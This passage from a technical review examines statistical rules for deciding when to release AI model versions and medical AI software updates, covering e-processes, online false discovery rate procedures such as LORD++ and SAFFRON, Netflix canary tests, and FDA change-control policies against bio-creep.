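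With several criteria, the developer can run a separate e-process for each and release the candidate once all of them have reached 20. As with the 32 criteria in the previous section, the threshold does not have to change with the number of criteria.

The guarantee also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, but human testers usually look for weak spots instead. The method in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor choose each case based on earlier results, and it uses two e-processes. One measures evidence that the system performs badly on some sizeable group of cases. The other measures evidence against the assumption that this auditor's search will find such a group within a set number of cases, and the system passes when that evidence is strong enough. In their simulations,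 auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems with a serious weakness. These passes were formally correct, since the auditors' searches had failed, but they gave little evidence of whether the systems were safe.

### Netflix's software releases

Netflix uses sequential tests to catch faults while it is releasing new software. In a *canary test*, a small random group of users receives the new version and a similar group keeps the old one. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, explain that developers had been checking ordinary significance tests repeatedly to catch faults early. To measure how often this causes false alarms, they simulated 100 comparisons of two identical versions, testing at the 5% level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests raised 64 and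 57 false alarms, while the sequential test raised none.

In one real release, the sequential test took about 65 seconds to detect an increase in the delay between pressing play and the video starting. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that prevented playback on several kinds of device. The previous method would have needed at least 30 minutes.

Continuous checking requires more data than a single look. The test draws a confidence band around the distribution of delays in each group. After 5,000 observations, the sequential band is about twice as wide as one designed for a single look, so equal precision takes more than four times the data. Netflix can collect that much because popular devices send results every second, but an AI developer who pays experts to grade each answer may not be able to afford it.

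These tests assume that the new version is no worse, so their 5% limit applies to false blocks. A developer who released the software because the tests raised no alarm would be using the "no detected harm" rule. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a second stopping rule. The new version passes only when the confidence band shows that the share of delays longer than any given time has risen by less than a set tolerance. This non-inferiority test remains valid under continuous checking.

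### An AI workflow that decides when to answer

Many AI systems write an answer, check it with an automatic verifier and revise it until it passes. Each revision gives a wrong answer another chance to score high. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) adds an e-process to determine when the system may release its answer. The null hypothesis is that the workflow cannot reliably solve the given task.

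The method needs to know how impressive a high score is. Cho and Sun first run the workflow on other tasks, identify the wrong answers with a stricter check and keep the highest-scoring ones as a reference pool. When a new answer receives score S, its p-value is

p = (1 + number of pool scores at or above S) / (pool size + 1).

A betting function converts each p-value into a multiplier. The multiplier is larger for smaller p-values and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The system releases its current answer when the product of the multipliers reaches 1/α. If that doesn't happen within a set number of steps, the system gives no answer.

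The guarantee that the system answers an unsolvable task with probability at most α depends on an assumption about the pool. On such tasks, whatever has happened so far, the next score must be no more likely to be high than a score drawn at random from the pool. Cho and Sun calculate that if this assumption is slightly wrong, with each step's p-value distribution off by at most ε, the limit after T steps rises to α(1 + Bε)^T, where B is the largest multiplier. The largest multiplier in their worked examples was about 1.56, so an ε of 0.05 over ten steps would raise a 5% limit to 10.6%.

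They tested the method on short Python problems, using a small coding model that wrote ten programs in turn for each problem. The verifier ran 30 tests on each program, and another 70 hidden tests determined whether it was correct. The model wrote at least one correct program for 148 of the 178 evaluation problems and none for the other 30. The table compares the e-process with simpler rules, including one that releases the first program whose own p-value is at or below α.

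| Rule | Released on unsolved problems | Released on solved problems | Wrong among the latter releases | Average step of the latter releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process, α = 5% | 0% | 74% | 0.9% | 7.2 |
| E-process, α = 10% | 0% | 77% | 0% | 6.3 |
| E-process, α = 20% | 3.3% | 80% | 0% | 4.3 |
| Single p-value, α = 20% | 6.7% | 99% | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| Single p-value, α = 5% or 10% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
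| High and stable score | 23% | 93% | 2.9% | 2.5 |
| Model's own confidence | 77% | 78% | 12% | 2.0 |

The single p-value fails at the stricter levels because 24 of the 170 wrong programs in the pool had perfect scores. Even a perfect score therefore gives p = 25/171, or 0.146. The e-process can combine several such results. On one problem, the model wrote a wrong program first and correct ones from the second step on. The evidence rose from 0.95 to 1.48, then 2.30, and passed the threshold of 10 at step seven.

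No false releases in 30 problems is weak support for a 5% limit, since the 95% upper bound on the false-release rate is 9.5%. Another worked example shows a more serious problem. The model wrote ten wrong programs in a row, each with a score of 0.967, and the evidence grew by about 19% each time, reaching 5.5. The ten-step limit prevented an error, but at that rate the evidence would have passed 10 at step 14, and the system would have released a wrong program. A workflow that keeps repeating the same mistake breaks the assumption about the pool, because after nine identical scores the tenth is almost certain to be the same, while only about 21% of the pool scored that high.

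### From one candidate to a series of versions

Evidence can accumulate across the workflow's steps even though the Python program changes at each one, because the hypothesis is about the workflow and the problem, which stay the same. Retraining a model changes the hypothesis, which is now that the new version is unsafe. Suppose version 1 gives 300 harmless answers, raising the e-process described above to 15. If the developer carries that evidence over to version 2, it needs only 32 more harmless answers to pass, which a version with a 5% harm rate would give 19% of the time. The e-process therefore has to restart from 1 for each new version, and also when the developer changes a candidate's safety filter halfway through testing.

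Starting again gives each unsafe version a 5% chance of passing, so the errors add up over a series of releases as they did in the first section. A spending function designed for repeated looks at one version does not solve this. If a developer used the five O'Brien-Fleming levels for five unsafe versions, each tested on fresh prompts, the chance of a false release would be 7.2% instead of 5%, because the tests would no longer share data. The first version would also needlessly have to give more than 1,200 harmless answers in a row to pass.

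The developer has to divide the error budget among the versions first, then spend each version's share over the looks at that version. With a 5% budget and 24 versions, each share is 0.21% and the e-process threshold rises from 20 to 480. A version with no harmful answers then passes after 683 prompts, compared with 615 for a single planned look at the same level.

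## An endless stream of hypotheses: online false discovery rate procedures

A developer who knows there will be 24 versions can easily divide an error budget among them. If there is no planned last version, the developer can use an infinite series of shares, as in the first section, but the shares keep shrinking. If the k-th share is 6/(π²k²), a 5% budget gives the first test a level of 3.0%, the 24th 0.005% and the 1,000th 0.000003%. At the 1,000th test's level, the test that allows no harmful answers needs 1,723 prompts, and a safe version with a harm rate of 0.1% passes only 18% of the time. Medical researchers face the same problem on a much larger scale, and statisticians have developed procedures that limit the false discovery rate (FDR) instead of the chance of any error.

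### A database that keeps growing

*Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (Robertson and Wason, 2018) uses the example of the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, which aims to disable every protein-coding gene in the mouse, one at a time, and record the effects in a public database. Each new line of mice brings new hypotheses, and nobody knows how many there will be. The standard method of FDR control, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, ranks all the p-values together, so it can't be applied until the last one is in. An *online* procedure tests each hypothesis as it arrives, using only the results so far.

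Robertson and Wason applied several procedures to two sets of 172,328 p-values. The first set came from tests of whether a gene affects a trait, and the second from tests of whether that effect differs between the sexes. The table shows how many discoveries each procedure yielded at the 5% level.

| Procedure | Gene affects trait | Effect differs by sex |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35,575 | 20,887 |
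| Benjamini-Hochberg, all at once | 12,907 | 2,084 |
| SAFFRON (online) | 11,705 | 760 |
| LORD++ (online) | 8,543 | 1,193 |
| LOND (online) | 2,905 | 206 |
| Alpha-spending (online) | 795 | 60 |

Even if no gene had any effect, testing without correction would produce about 8,600 false discoveries in each column. Alpha-spending avoids this but makes less than a tenth as many discoveries as LORD++. The true effects are unknown, so we cannot tell from the counts how many discoveries were false.

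Their other example, the perpetual platform trial, is closer to a series of model releases. New treatments join the trial over the years, and investigators compare each with a shared control group. A successful treatment can become the new control, just as a released candidate becomes the incumbent.

### Alpha-investing

*α‐investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) introduced the first online procedure of this kind. The researcher has an account of *alpha-wealth*, draws on it to run tests, and adds to it with each discovery. To test at level a, the researcher stakes a/(1 − a). The researcher loses the stake if the test yields no discovery, and otherwise gets it back with a reward.

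Suppose the account starts at 0.05 and the reward is also 0.05. If a test at the 1% level makes no discovery, the account loses 0.0101 and falls to 0.0399. If the test makes a discovery, the account rises to 0.10. A researcher who keeps making discoveries can therefore keep testing at useful levels indefinitely. Foster and Stine proved that the method limits a modified FDR, the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries, which they describe as a weaker criterion than the FDR. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) extended the method to a wider family of rules, with large public databases in mind.

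In release testing, each release counts as a discovery, and each false release as a false discovery. Every release adds to the alpha-wealth the developer can use to test later versions.

### LORD++ step by step

LORD++, from Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, controls the FDR itself if the p-values are independent. The developer chooses a starting wealth W₀ and a series of weights γ₁, γ₂, … that never increase and add up to one. If τⱼ is the number of the version that was the j-th release, the level for version t is

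αₜ = W₀γₜ + (α − W₀)γₜ₋τ₁ + α(γₜ₋τ₂ + γₜ₋τ₃ + …),

counting only releases before version t. The starting wealth and each release thus pay out gradually over later tests.

With α = 0.05, W₀ = 0.025 and the weights 6/(π²k²), the first three weights are γ₁ = 0.608, γ₂ = 0.152 and γ₃ = 0.068. Version 1 has a level of 0.025 × 0.608, or 1.52%. If it fails, version 2 has a level of 0.025 × 0.152, or 0.38%. If version 2 passes, it becomes the first release, and version 3 gets 0.025 × 0.068 + 0.025 × 0.608, or 1.69%. If version 3 passes too, version 4 gets 3.51%. The last column of the table continues this case with failures from version 4 on.

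| Version | All earlier versions passed | All earlier versions failed | Only versions 2 and 3 passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52% | 1.52% | 1.52% |
| 2 | 1.90% | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 3.59% | 0.17% | 1.69% |
| 4 | 4.06% | 0.095% | 3.51% |
| 5 | 4.29% | 0.061% | 0.99% |
| 6 | 4.43% | 0.042% | 0.47% |
| 24 | 4.87% | 0.0026% | 0.013% |

The expected number of false releases is at most the total of the levels used on unsafe versions. LORD++ keeps the total of all levels at or below α times the number of releases, so the share of false releases stays at or below α on average. Each release after the first therefore adds 0.05 to the total level available for testing. The first adds only α − W₀, because the FDR formula divides by one whether there have been no releases or one.

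### What SAFFRON adds

LORD++ deducts wealth for every test, including tests of safe versions, which cannot produce a false release. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2019) reduces this waste by estimating how much of the wealth is used on true null hypotheses. It deducts wealth only for tests whose p-value is above a cutoff λ, usually 0.5. The deduction is the test's level divided by 1 − λ, or twice the level at the usual cutoff. Unsafe versions tend to have high p-values and safe ones low p-values, so the deductions come mainly from tests of unsafe versions.

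The levels can then rise far above 5%. With the same weights and starting wealth as before, a developer whose first 23 versions all passed would test version 24 at a level of 35%. The clean-sheet test for a 1% harm rate would then need only 105 prompts, and a version with twice the permitted harm rate would pass it 12% of the time. Near misses also use up no wealth. If the first 23 versions all failed but had p-values below 0.5, version 24 would still have a level of 0.76%.

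SAFFRON does best when real effects are common, which is why it did better than LORD++ in the first column of the mouse table and worse in the second. It also relies more on the tests being independent than LORD++ does. In simulations by Robertson and Wason with 1,000 correlated tests, SAFFRON's FDR reached about 8% against a target of 5%, while LORD++ stayed within the target.

### Leniency earned by earlier releases

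Under LORD++, the developer with 23 passes tests version 24 at a significance level of 4.87%, almost as if it were the only test, while the developer with 23 failures tests it at 0.0026%. In the clean-sheet test, the first developer needs 301 harmless answers in a row and the second needs 1,049. If version 24's harm rate is exactly at the limit, the first developer is about 1,850 times as likely to release it, even though an unsafe version would be just as harmful in either case.

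Ramdas, Yang and colleagues call this effect *piggybacking*. It matters most when unsafe versions follow a run of safe ones. Suppose that after 23 safe releases the developer changes its training method, and the next five versions are unsafe, with harm rates at the limit. The chance that at least one of the five passes is 8.8%. If the first 23 versions had failed, the chance would be 0.011%. With a 5% budget divided equally among 24 versions, it would be about 1%.

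A good record is some evidence that the next version is safe, if the developer keeps working in the same way. But LORD++ makes later tests more lenient after every pass, even if the training method has changed or the released version was unsafe, so one false release makes the next more likely. A developer could deliberately gain leniency by releasing a run of trivial updates before a risky one. A developer who fixes the problem after 23 failures, however, has little chance of proving it. A version with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass the 1,049-prompt test only 35% of the time.

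The size of the effect depends on the weights. The default weights that Ramdas, Yang and colleagues suggest decline much more slowly, so that they last for thousands of tests. With these weights, version 24 would be tested at a level of about 0.7% after 23 passes and 0.004% after 23 failures, which is still a more than 100-fold difference.

The more basic difficulty is that these rules limit only the expected share of releases that are unsafe. An FDR of 5% over 24 releases allows 1.2 unsafe releases on average. Once a developer has 23 releases known to be safe, it could release version 24 without testing it, and the share of unsafe releases would still be at most 1 in 24, or 4.2%. A version slightly over the harm limit also adds as much to the FDR as one that helps users build weapons.

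Ramdas, Yang and colleagues offer a way to give some errors more weight, but it makes the more heavily weighted tests easier to pass. They intended it for important discoveries that a researcher would not want to miss. A developer worried about severe harm needs the more heavily weighted tests to be harder to pass.

### When an FDR limit makes sense

LORD++ never runs out of power as long as some versions pass. If every second version passes, the level eventually settles into alternating between 3.75% after a release and 1.25% after a failure. At those levels, a version with a harm rate of 0.1% passes the clean-sheet test 72% and 65% of the time, respectively, compared with 18% for the 1,000th version under alpha-spending.

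Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) suits errors that are frequent, small and reversible, such as a slightly worse wording of refusals that the developer can undo within a day. It also suits early screening. Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, recommend the FDR for choosing promising candidates before more extensive studies. Robertson and Wason accept a 10% FDR in their simulated platform trial because successful treatments then go through a confirmatory trial. A developer could use an FDR rule to decide which versions go to expensive expert testing, then apply a stricter limit to the release itself.

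Even for screening, the advantage is less certain in a short series. In the simulated platform trial with 25 treatments, plain Bonferroni division found more of the effective treatments than LORD++ or SAFFRON did when fewer than a quarter were effective, and LOND, a simpler online rule, found even more. LORD++ does better when most candidates are good, as a successful developer might expect theirs to be. But the false discovery rate is an average over many hypothetical series, and the proportion of false discoveries in a single short series can be far from it. In one simulated trial of ten cancer treatments, chosen to show how far results can stray, two of LORD++'s six discoveries were false, against a target of 10%.

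### Decaying memory

To reduce piggybacking, Ramdas, Yang and colleagues propose a *decaying-memory FDR*, in which each decision counts for less as it gets older. With a decay factor δ of 0.99, a release counts for 1% less with every later test. They simulated 1,000 tests in which most effects were real, followed by 1,000 in which few were. Under ordinary LORD++, the share of false discoveries rose sharply after the change. The decaying version made the rise much smaller and lost little power. Its proof, like that of LORD++, assumes independent p-values.

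Discounting older releases has little effect for a developer with a short series. With δ = 0.99 and the earlier weights, the level for version 24 after 23 passes falls only from 4.87% to 4.76%. Even if each release lost half its value with every later test, the level would be 1.77%, because most of the leniency comes from the most recent releases.

Decay also helps with the opposite problem, *alpha-death*, in which a long run of tests without a discovery leaves almost no wealth for further tests. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) calls this the biggest practical problem in its field and adapts LORD and SAFFRON to avoid it. In the version by Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, a researcher whose wealth is nearly gone can stop testing until the old discoveries have lost most of their weight, then start again with full wealth. This is reasonable for a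 company testing website designs, but for model releases it would mean a new allowance for unsafe versions after every pause, with no limit on how many the developer releases in the long run.

### Versions that share test prompts

LORD++ requires each test's false positive rate to stay within its assigned level, whatever the earlier decisions were. Fisher (2022), in *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON*, proves that for well-designed tests this is possible only if the p-value is independent of the information used to set the level. Suppose versions 23 and 24 have similar training and face the same 300 prompts. If version 23 is unsafe but passes because the prompts happen to miss its weaknesses, version 24 will probably pass for the same reason, and version 23's pass will also have raised version 24's level. With fresh random prompts for each version, the sampling errors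 are independent even if the models are closely related. Fisher also shows that dependence is harmless if it is positive and confined to a group of nearby tests, and the developer sets each level using only results from outside that group.

The e-LOND procedure of Xu and Ramdas works under any dependence between the results. It uses e-values, the measure of evidence behind the e-processes of the previous section. If R versions have passed so far, the level for version t is

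αₜ = αγₜ(R + 1),

and the version passes if its e-value E is at least 1/αₜ. The proof is short. If an unsafe version passes, there are at least R + 1 releases in the end, so it adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the share of false releases. Since αₜE is at least 1 whenever the version passes, this addition is never more than αₜE/(R + 1), which equals αγₜE. For an unsafe version, E averages at most 1, so the average addition is at most αγₜ. The weights add up to one, so the total is at most α. No step requires the tests to be independent. But if the developer trained an unsafe version on the test prompts, E could average far more than 1 and the proof would fail.

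For 24 planned versions with equal weights, the threshold for version 24 is 480 if no earlier version passed, the same as under Bonferroni division, and 20 if all 23 did. So e-LOND is never stricter than Bonferroni division, but it has the same leniency problem as LORD++. In simulations of 1,000 hypotheses, Xu and Ramdas compared it with a rule that ignores any earlier result that might be related to the current one. e-LOND found more of the real effects once each result could depend on those 150 to 250 places away.

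Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, aim for more power by making a stronger assumption. For an unsafe version, each e-value must average at most 1 given all the earlier decisions, and reusing prompts can violate this assumption. Their e-LORD procedure uses a fraction of the remaining budget on each test. Discoveries do not add to the budget, but the test level still grows with R + 1. They searched New York taxi records for half-hours with unusual passenger numbers. At a 10% target, e-LORD made 47 discoveries and the related e-SAFFRON made 46, compared with 33 for e-LOND. Between 6% and 9% of each procedure's discoveries fell outside the known unusual periods. Both new procedures have decaying-memory versions.

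### Learning from deployment

After a release, the developer may find out whether the version was really safe. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, use such information in a method called GAIF. When a past discovery turns out to be real, its test could not have produced a false discovery, so GAIF returns the wealth that the test used. The level for version t becomes

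αₜ = (LORD++ level) + Σ γₜ₋ⱼαⱼ,

where the sum covers earlier versions that have proved safe. The developer can receive this information late, or only for the versions it released. The FDR guarantee requires independent p-values, though Lu and colleagues also give a version for dependence between nearby tests, which controls the modified FDR.

GAIF found many more real effects than the other methods in the paper's experiments. In one, which aimed to pick out noisy aircraft wing sections with a target FDR of 30%, GAIF found 68% of them, SAFFRON 14% and LORD++ 1%. But GAIF also chose the best of three prediction models at each step, while the other methods used one at random. It also received the true label for every case, including those it had not selected, whereas a model developer seldom learns how a blocked version would have behaved in use. In simulations with feedback only on discoveries,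 GAIF still had more power than LORD++, but the SAFFRON-based version gained nothing, because SAFFRON already leaves tests that lead to discoveries out of its error budget.

The extra wealth makes the leniency much worse for safety decisions. With the same weights as before, a developer whose 23 releases have all proved safe would test version 24 at a level of about 44%. The method also assumes that the feedback is correct, but serious misuse of a model may take months to be discovered, or may never be. If a released version turns out to be unsafe, the developer keeps the wealth that it earned, so the next test is no stricter than it would have been under LORD++.

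## Updates to medical AI software

The procedures in the previous section assume that the standard each version must meet has already been chosen. For an update, the standard is usually an earlier version, and choosing the wrong one can let quality decline steadily even if every test result is correct. Statisticians have studied this problem for medical software, where regulators must decide which updates a manufacturer may release without asking them first.

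### From locked algorithms to planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans or monitors patients. It used to approve only *locked* algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and manufacturers needed a new review for each significant change. In 2019, the agency proposed that manufacturers describe in advance their planned changes and how they would test them. Once the agency approved the plan, manufacturers would be able to release any update that followed it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) pointed out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the proposal did not include a specific testing rule, and they designed and compared several.

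A December 2022 law gave these *predetermined change control plans* a legal basis. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The guidance also explains which changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

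In the 2024 edition of the same guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to fix the acceptance criteria and statistical tests for each planned change beforehand, and to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. One example is a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer may release a retrained version without a new application if it gives significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. If the retrained version can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to add that use, because the plan did not cover it.

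A plan should include tests of the whole device after each change and for all the planned changes together. But the recommendations on performance testing include no limit on the total chance of error over a series of updates. A manufacturer could test every update at the 5% level, and the errors would add up as described in the first section. If an update fails for a reason unrelated to the plan, the manufacturer may test it again. Repeated attempts make an unacceptable update more likely to pass, so this risk depends partly on how strictly manufacturers judge whether a failure is unrelated to the plan.

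The FDA acknowledges that some of the methods are still missing. Its *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes research into how manufacturers could safely reuse test data, which are expensive to collect. In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it aims to draft guidance on these devices within its 2027 financial year. Other countries may follow the American approach to updates. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how its members could introduce predetermined change control plans (PCCPs).

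### What counts as an acceptable update

ContaCT, one of the products Feng and colleagues discuss, looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. In the manufacturer's study, its *sensitivity*, the share of blockages it detected, was 87%. Its *specificity*, the share of scans without a blockage that it correctly cleared, was 89%. An update could easily improve one of these at the expense of the other, for instance by alerting the specialist more readily.

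Let mₖ(f) be the true performance of version f on criterion k, with higher values better, and let εₖ be the tolerance for that criterion. Feng and colleagues call version g an acceptable update to version f if

mₖ(g) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for every k, and mₖ(g) > mₖ(f) for at least one k.

So the update must be non-inferior on every criterion and better on at least one. With a tolerance of five percentage points, a version of ContaCT with 85% sensitivity and 91% specificity would be acceptable. A version with 81% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be unacceptable because it loses six points of sensitivity, and a version with 86% sensitivity and 88% specificity would be unacceptable because it improves neither. Spotify's rule for product changes has the same form, except that here every criterion is both a guardrail and a possible success metric.

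The requirement for some improvement comes from experience with drugs. Feng and colleagues cite cases in which manufacturers made changes of no medical value to extend a patent or to make it harder for competitors to compare their products. An AI developer who only wants to know whether a new model is still safe could drop the improvement requirement and test only for non-inferiority.

### Bio-creep

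A series of acceptable updates can produce a clearly unacceptable version, because the tolerated losses add up. Suppose a manufacturer starts with ContaCT's figures. Each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next. Feng and colleagues use steps of this size in one of their simulations.

| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the previous version | Acceptable compared with the original |
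|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.00% | 89.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 84.50% | 90.25% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 85.75% | 87.75% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 83.25% | 89.00% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 84.50% | 86.50% | Yes | No |
| 8 | 82.00% | 84.00% | Yes | No |
| 16 | 77.00% | 79.00% | Yes | No |

Out of 1,000 patients with a blocked artery, the original software misses 130 and the sixteenth update misses 230, even though each version is an acceptable update to the one before. This gradual decline is called *bio-creep*, a term from drug research, where it can happen if each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last drug that passed a non-inferiority test.

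Bio-creep differs from the errors in the earlier sections because it doesn't depend on chance. The figures in the table are true values, so passing these updates is not a testing error. More test data would only make the updates more likely to pass. A Bonferroni correction wouldn't stop the decline either, because with enough data each update would pass at any significance level.

Comparing each update with the original would stop this chain at the second update, because that update is worse than the original on both measures. But once a product has improved, the original becomes a lenient standard. Suppose later versions of ContaCT had reached 97% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The manufacturer could then release 15 updates like those in the table and lose most of the gain, while every version remained acceptable against both the original and its predecessor. The two comparisons that the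 FDA recommends would therefore not protect improvements made since the first approval.

Feng and colleagues instead compare each candidate with every version approved so far. If no test gives a wrong result, performance on each criterion stays within the tolerance of the best value any approved version has reached.

### Limiting the number of bad approvals

Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. Their first error measure, the *bad approval count*, is the expected number of bad approvals within the last W time points. It covers both bio-creep and errors due to chance. In the first section's terms, it is the expected number of false releases over a limited period.

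To control this count, they propose a policy called BAC. A candidate must pass a comparison with every approved version, so by the intersection-union argument each comparison can use the candidate's full level. The difficulty is that a candidate can stay under test for several periods, with a spending function governing the repeated looks, and another version may be approved in the meantime. If version 2 enters testing while version 1 is still under test and version 1 then passes, the manufacturer must also compare version 2 with version 1.

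The policy allows for this through *gate-keeping*. The manufacturer lists the comparisons in a fixed order, from the oldest reference version to the newest, including versions that might be approved while the candidate waits. It runs each comparison at the full level and stops at the first failure. This keeps the chance of a bad approval within that level, as in the ordered search among candidates described earlier. If versions tend to improve, the oldest are the easiest to beat, so starting with them also gives a good candidate its best chance.

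The manufacturer chooses the level αₜ for each candidate so that

sum of αₜ over all tests due to end within the window ≤ α.

This is Bonferroni division over a moving window. When a test drops out of the window, its share of the error budget becomes available again. With α = 0.2 and a window of 15 months, a manufacturer that proposes one candidate a month can test each at a level of about 1.3%.

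The window keeps the tests from becoming ever stricter, but it limits only the rate of bad approvals. Ten years contain eight such windows, so the policy would allow up to 1.6 bad approvals on average. An infinite window would cap the average total at 0.2 indefinitely, but would eventually leave almost no error budget for new candidates. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggest that human experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

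### Wealth earned only by real improvement

Some manufacturers may accept an occasional drop in performance if the product improves on average. Feng and colleagues propose a second policy for them, BABR, which allows more bad approvals when there is more genuine progress. It is a form of alpha-investing, but an approval alone does not increase the alpha-wealth.

The policy keeps a separate record of *benchmarks*. A new benchmark must be an approved version that has proved superior to the previous benchmark, meaning at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The tolerance for this comparison is zero. The policy then controls two ratios within the window:

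bad approval ratio = bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

bad benchmark ratio = bad benchmarks / (1 + new benchmarks)

A bad benchmark is one that is not truly superior to its predecessor. The policy must also limit bad benchmarks, because each one would earn the manufacturer undeserved wealth. Both guarantees have the same form as Foster and Stine's modified FDR.

Dividing by the number of approvals, as an ordinary false discovery rate does, would be simpler, but a manufacturer could easily inflate that number. Feng and colleagues give the example of alternating between two versions that are acceptable updates to each other, such as one with 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity and another with 89% and 87%. Every switch would count as an approval, although the product would never improve. A manufacturer could also adjust the alarm threshold slightly each time, so that every version was a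 little more sensitive and a little less specific than all the earlier ones. None of these adjusted versions would qualify as a benchmark, because each loses some specificity. If they did count as benchmarks, twenty such approvals would raise the permitted number of bad approvals from 0.2 to 4.2.

This closes one of the loopholes in LORD++, in which a run of trivial releases earns as much leniency as a run of important ones, but it does not remove the leniency. With α = 0.2, four new benchmarks within the window would allow one bad approval on average, compared with 0.2 under the BAC policy. Progress on ordinary tasks would be a poor reason to relax a safety test for an AI model, unless the benchmarks were earned on safety criteria.

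### How the policies performed

Feng and colleagues simulated six policies for software judged on sensitivity and specificity, with a tolerance of five points on each.

- *Fixed* keeps the first version.
- *Blind* approves every candidate.
- *Baseline* tests each candidate against the original version at the 5% level.
- *Reset* tests each candidate against the latest approved version at the 5% level.
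- *BAC* and *BABR* are the policies described above, with α = 0.2 and a window of 15 time points.

They tried these policies on four kinds of developer. In "gradual decline", the developer proposes trade-offs like those in the table for ContaCT. In "ups and downs", the candidates improve for 15 time points, then alternate between ten time points of getting worse and ten of getting better. In "more data", the developer retrains the same kind of model on a growing data set. In "large gains", each candidate is four points better than the current version on both measures. The first table shows the expected number of bad approvals in the worst window.

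| Policy | Gradual decline | Ups and downs | More data | Large gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind | – | 15.00 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 6.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Reset | 1.18 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |
| BAC | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| BABR | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The second table shows the sensitivity of the version in use, averaged over the whole simulation, which Feng and colleagues call cumulative utility. The order is almost the same for specificity.

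| Policy | Gradual decline | Ups and downs | More data | Large gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Blind | – | 76.2% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 78.1% | 76.6% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 76.1% | 79.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 78.4% | 78.7% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 78.4% | 78.7% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

As expected, Reset permitted bio-creep. In the gradual-decline scenario, it approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%. Its bad approval ratio reached 0.54, far above the 0.2 target for BABR. The BAC and BABR policies approved about one update each and rejected the rest. Feng and colleagues left the Blind policy out of this scenario because it always ended with a useless version.

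But Reset had the highest utility in the "ups and downs" scenario, with only 0.02 bad approvals. A worsening candidate in that scenario is usually worse than the current version on both measures, so comparing it with the latest version is enough to catch it. Reset also tests at 5%, whereas BAC has to divide its 20% among all the candidates in a window. A test at 1.3% needs about 50% more data than one at 5% to have the same power. Baseline did badly in this scenario because it kept comparing candidates with the weak original long after the product had improved, and it approved over 40 versions.

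Protection against bio-creep therefore means lower sensitivity in some scenarios. Reset's average sensitivity was 0.4 points higher than BAC's in the "ups and downs" and 1.8 points higher with large gains. In the gradual decline, it was 2.3 points lower and still falling. A manufacturer that trusts its own developers might prefer Reset, but a regulator has to consider what the least careful manufacturer will propose. BABR's extra flexibility helped little even with large gains, where its average sensitivity was only 0.4 points higher than BAC's.

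Much of the harm from a cautious policy comes from delaying improvements. In the "more data" scenario, Blind's average sensitivity was almost ten points higher than BAC's, but the final versions were nearly equal, at 95.8% and 95.2%. A cautious policy can catch up because a manufacturer that misses several small improvements can still detect their combined effect. Suppose two versions disagree on 10% of patients with the disease. Showing that one has higher sensitivity, at the 5% level with 80% power, takes about 6,200 patients with the disease if the true difference is one point, but only about 380 if four such improvements have raised it to four points.

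The same scenario also shows a weakness of the bad approval count. Blind had 3.84 bad approvals in its worst window, yet it had the highest utility. Once the models stop improving, random variation in training makes some of them slightly worse than an earlier version on both measures, and approving one of these adds as much to the count as approving a disastrous update. An AI developer would need to set the tolerances so that only a meaningful loss of safety counts as a bad approval.

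Each figure is an average over 50 simulated runs, so 0.02 means one bad approval in all 50 runs. For a policy that made none, the 95% upper bound on the chance of any bad approval in a run is 5.8%. This is well below the 20% allowance, though the simulations cover only a few kinds of developer.

### When the patients or the diagnoses change

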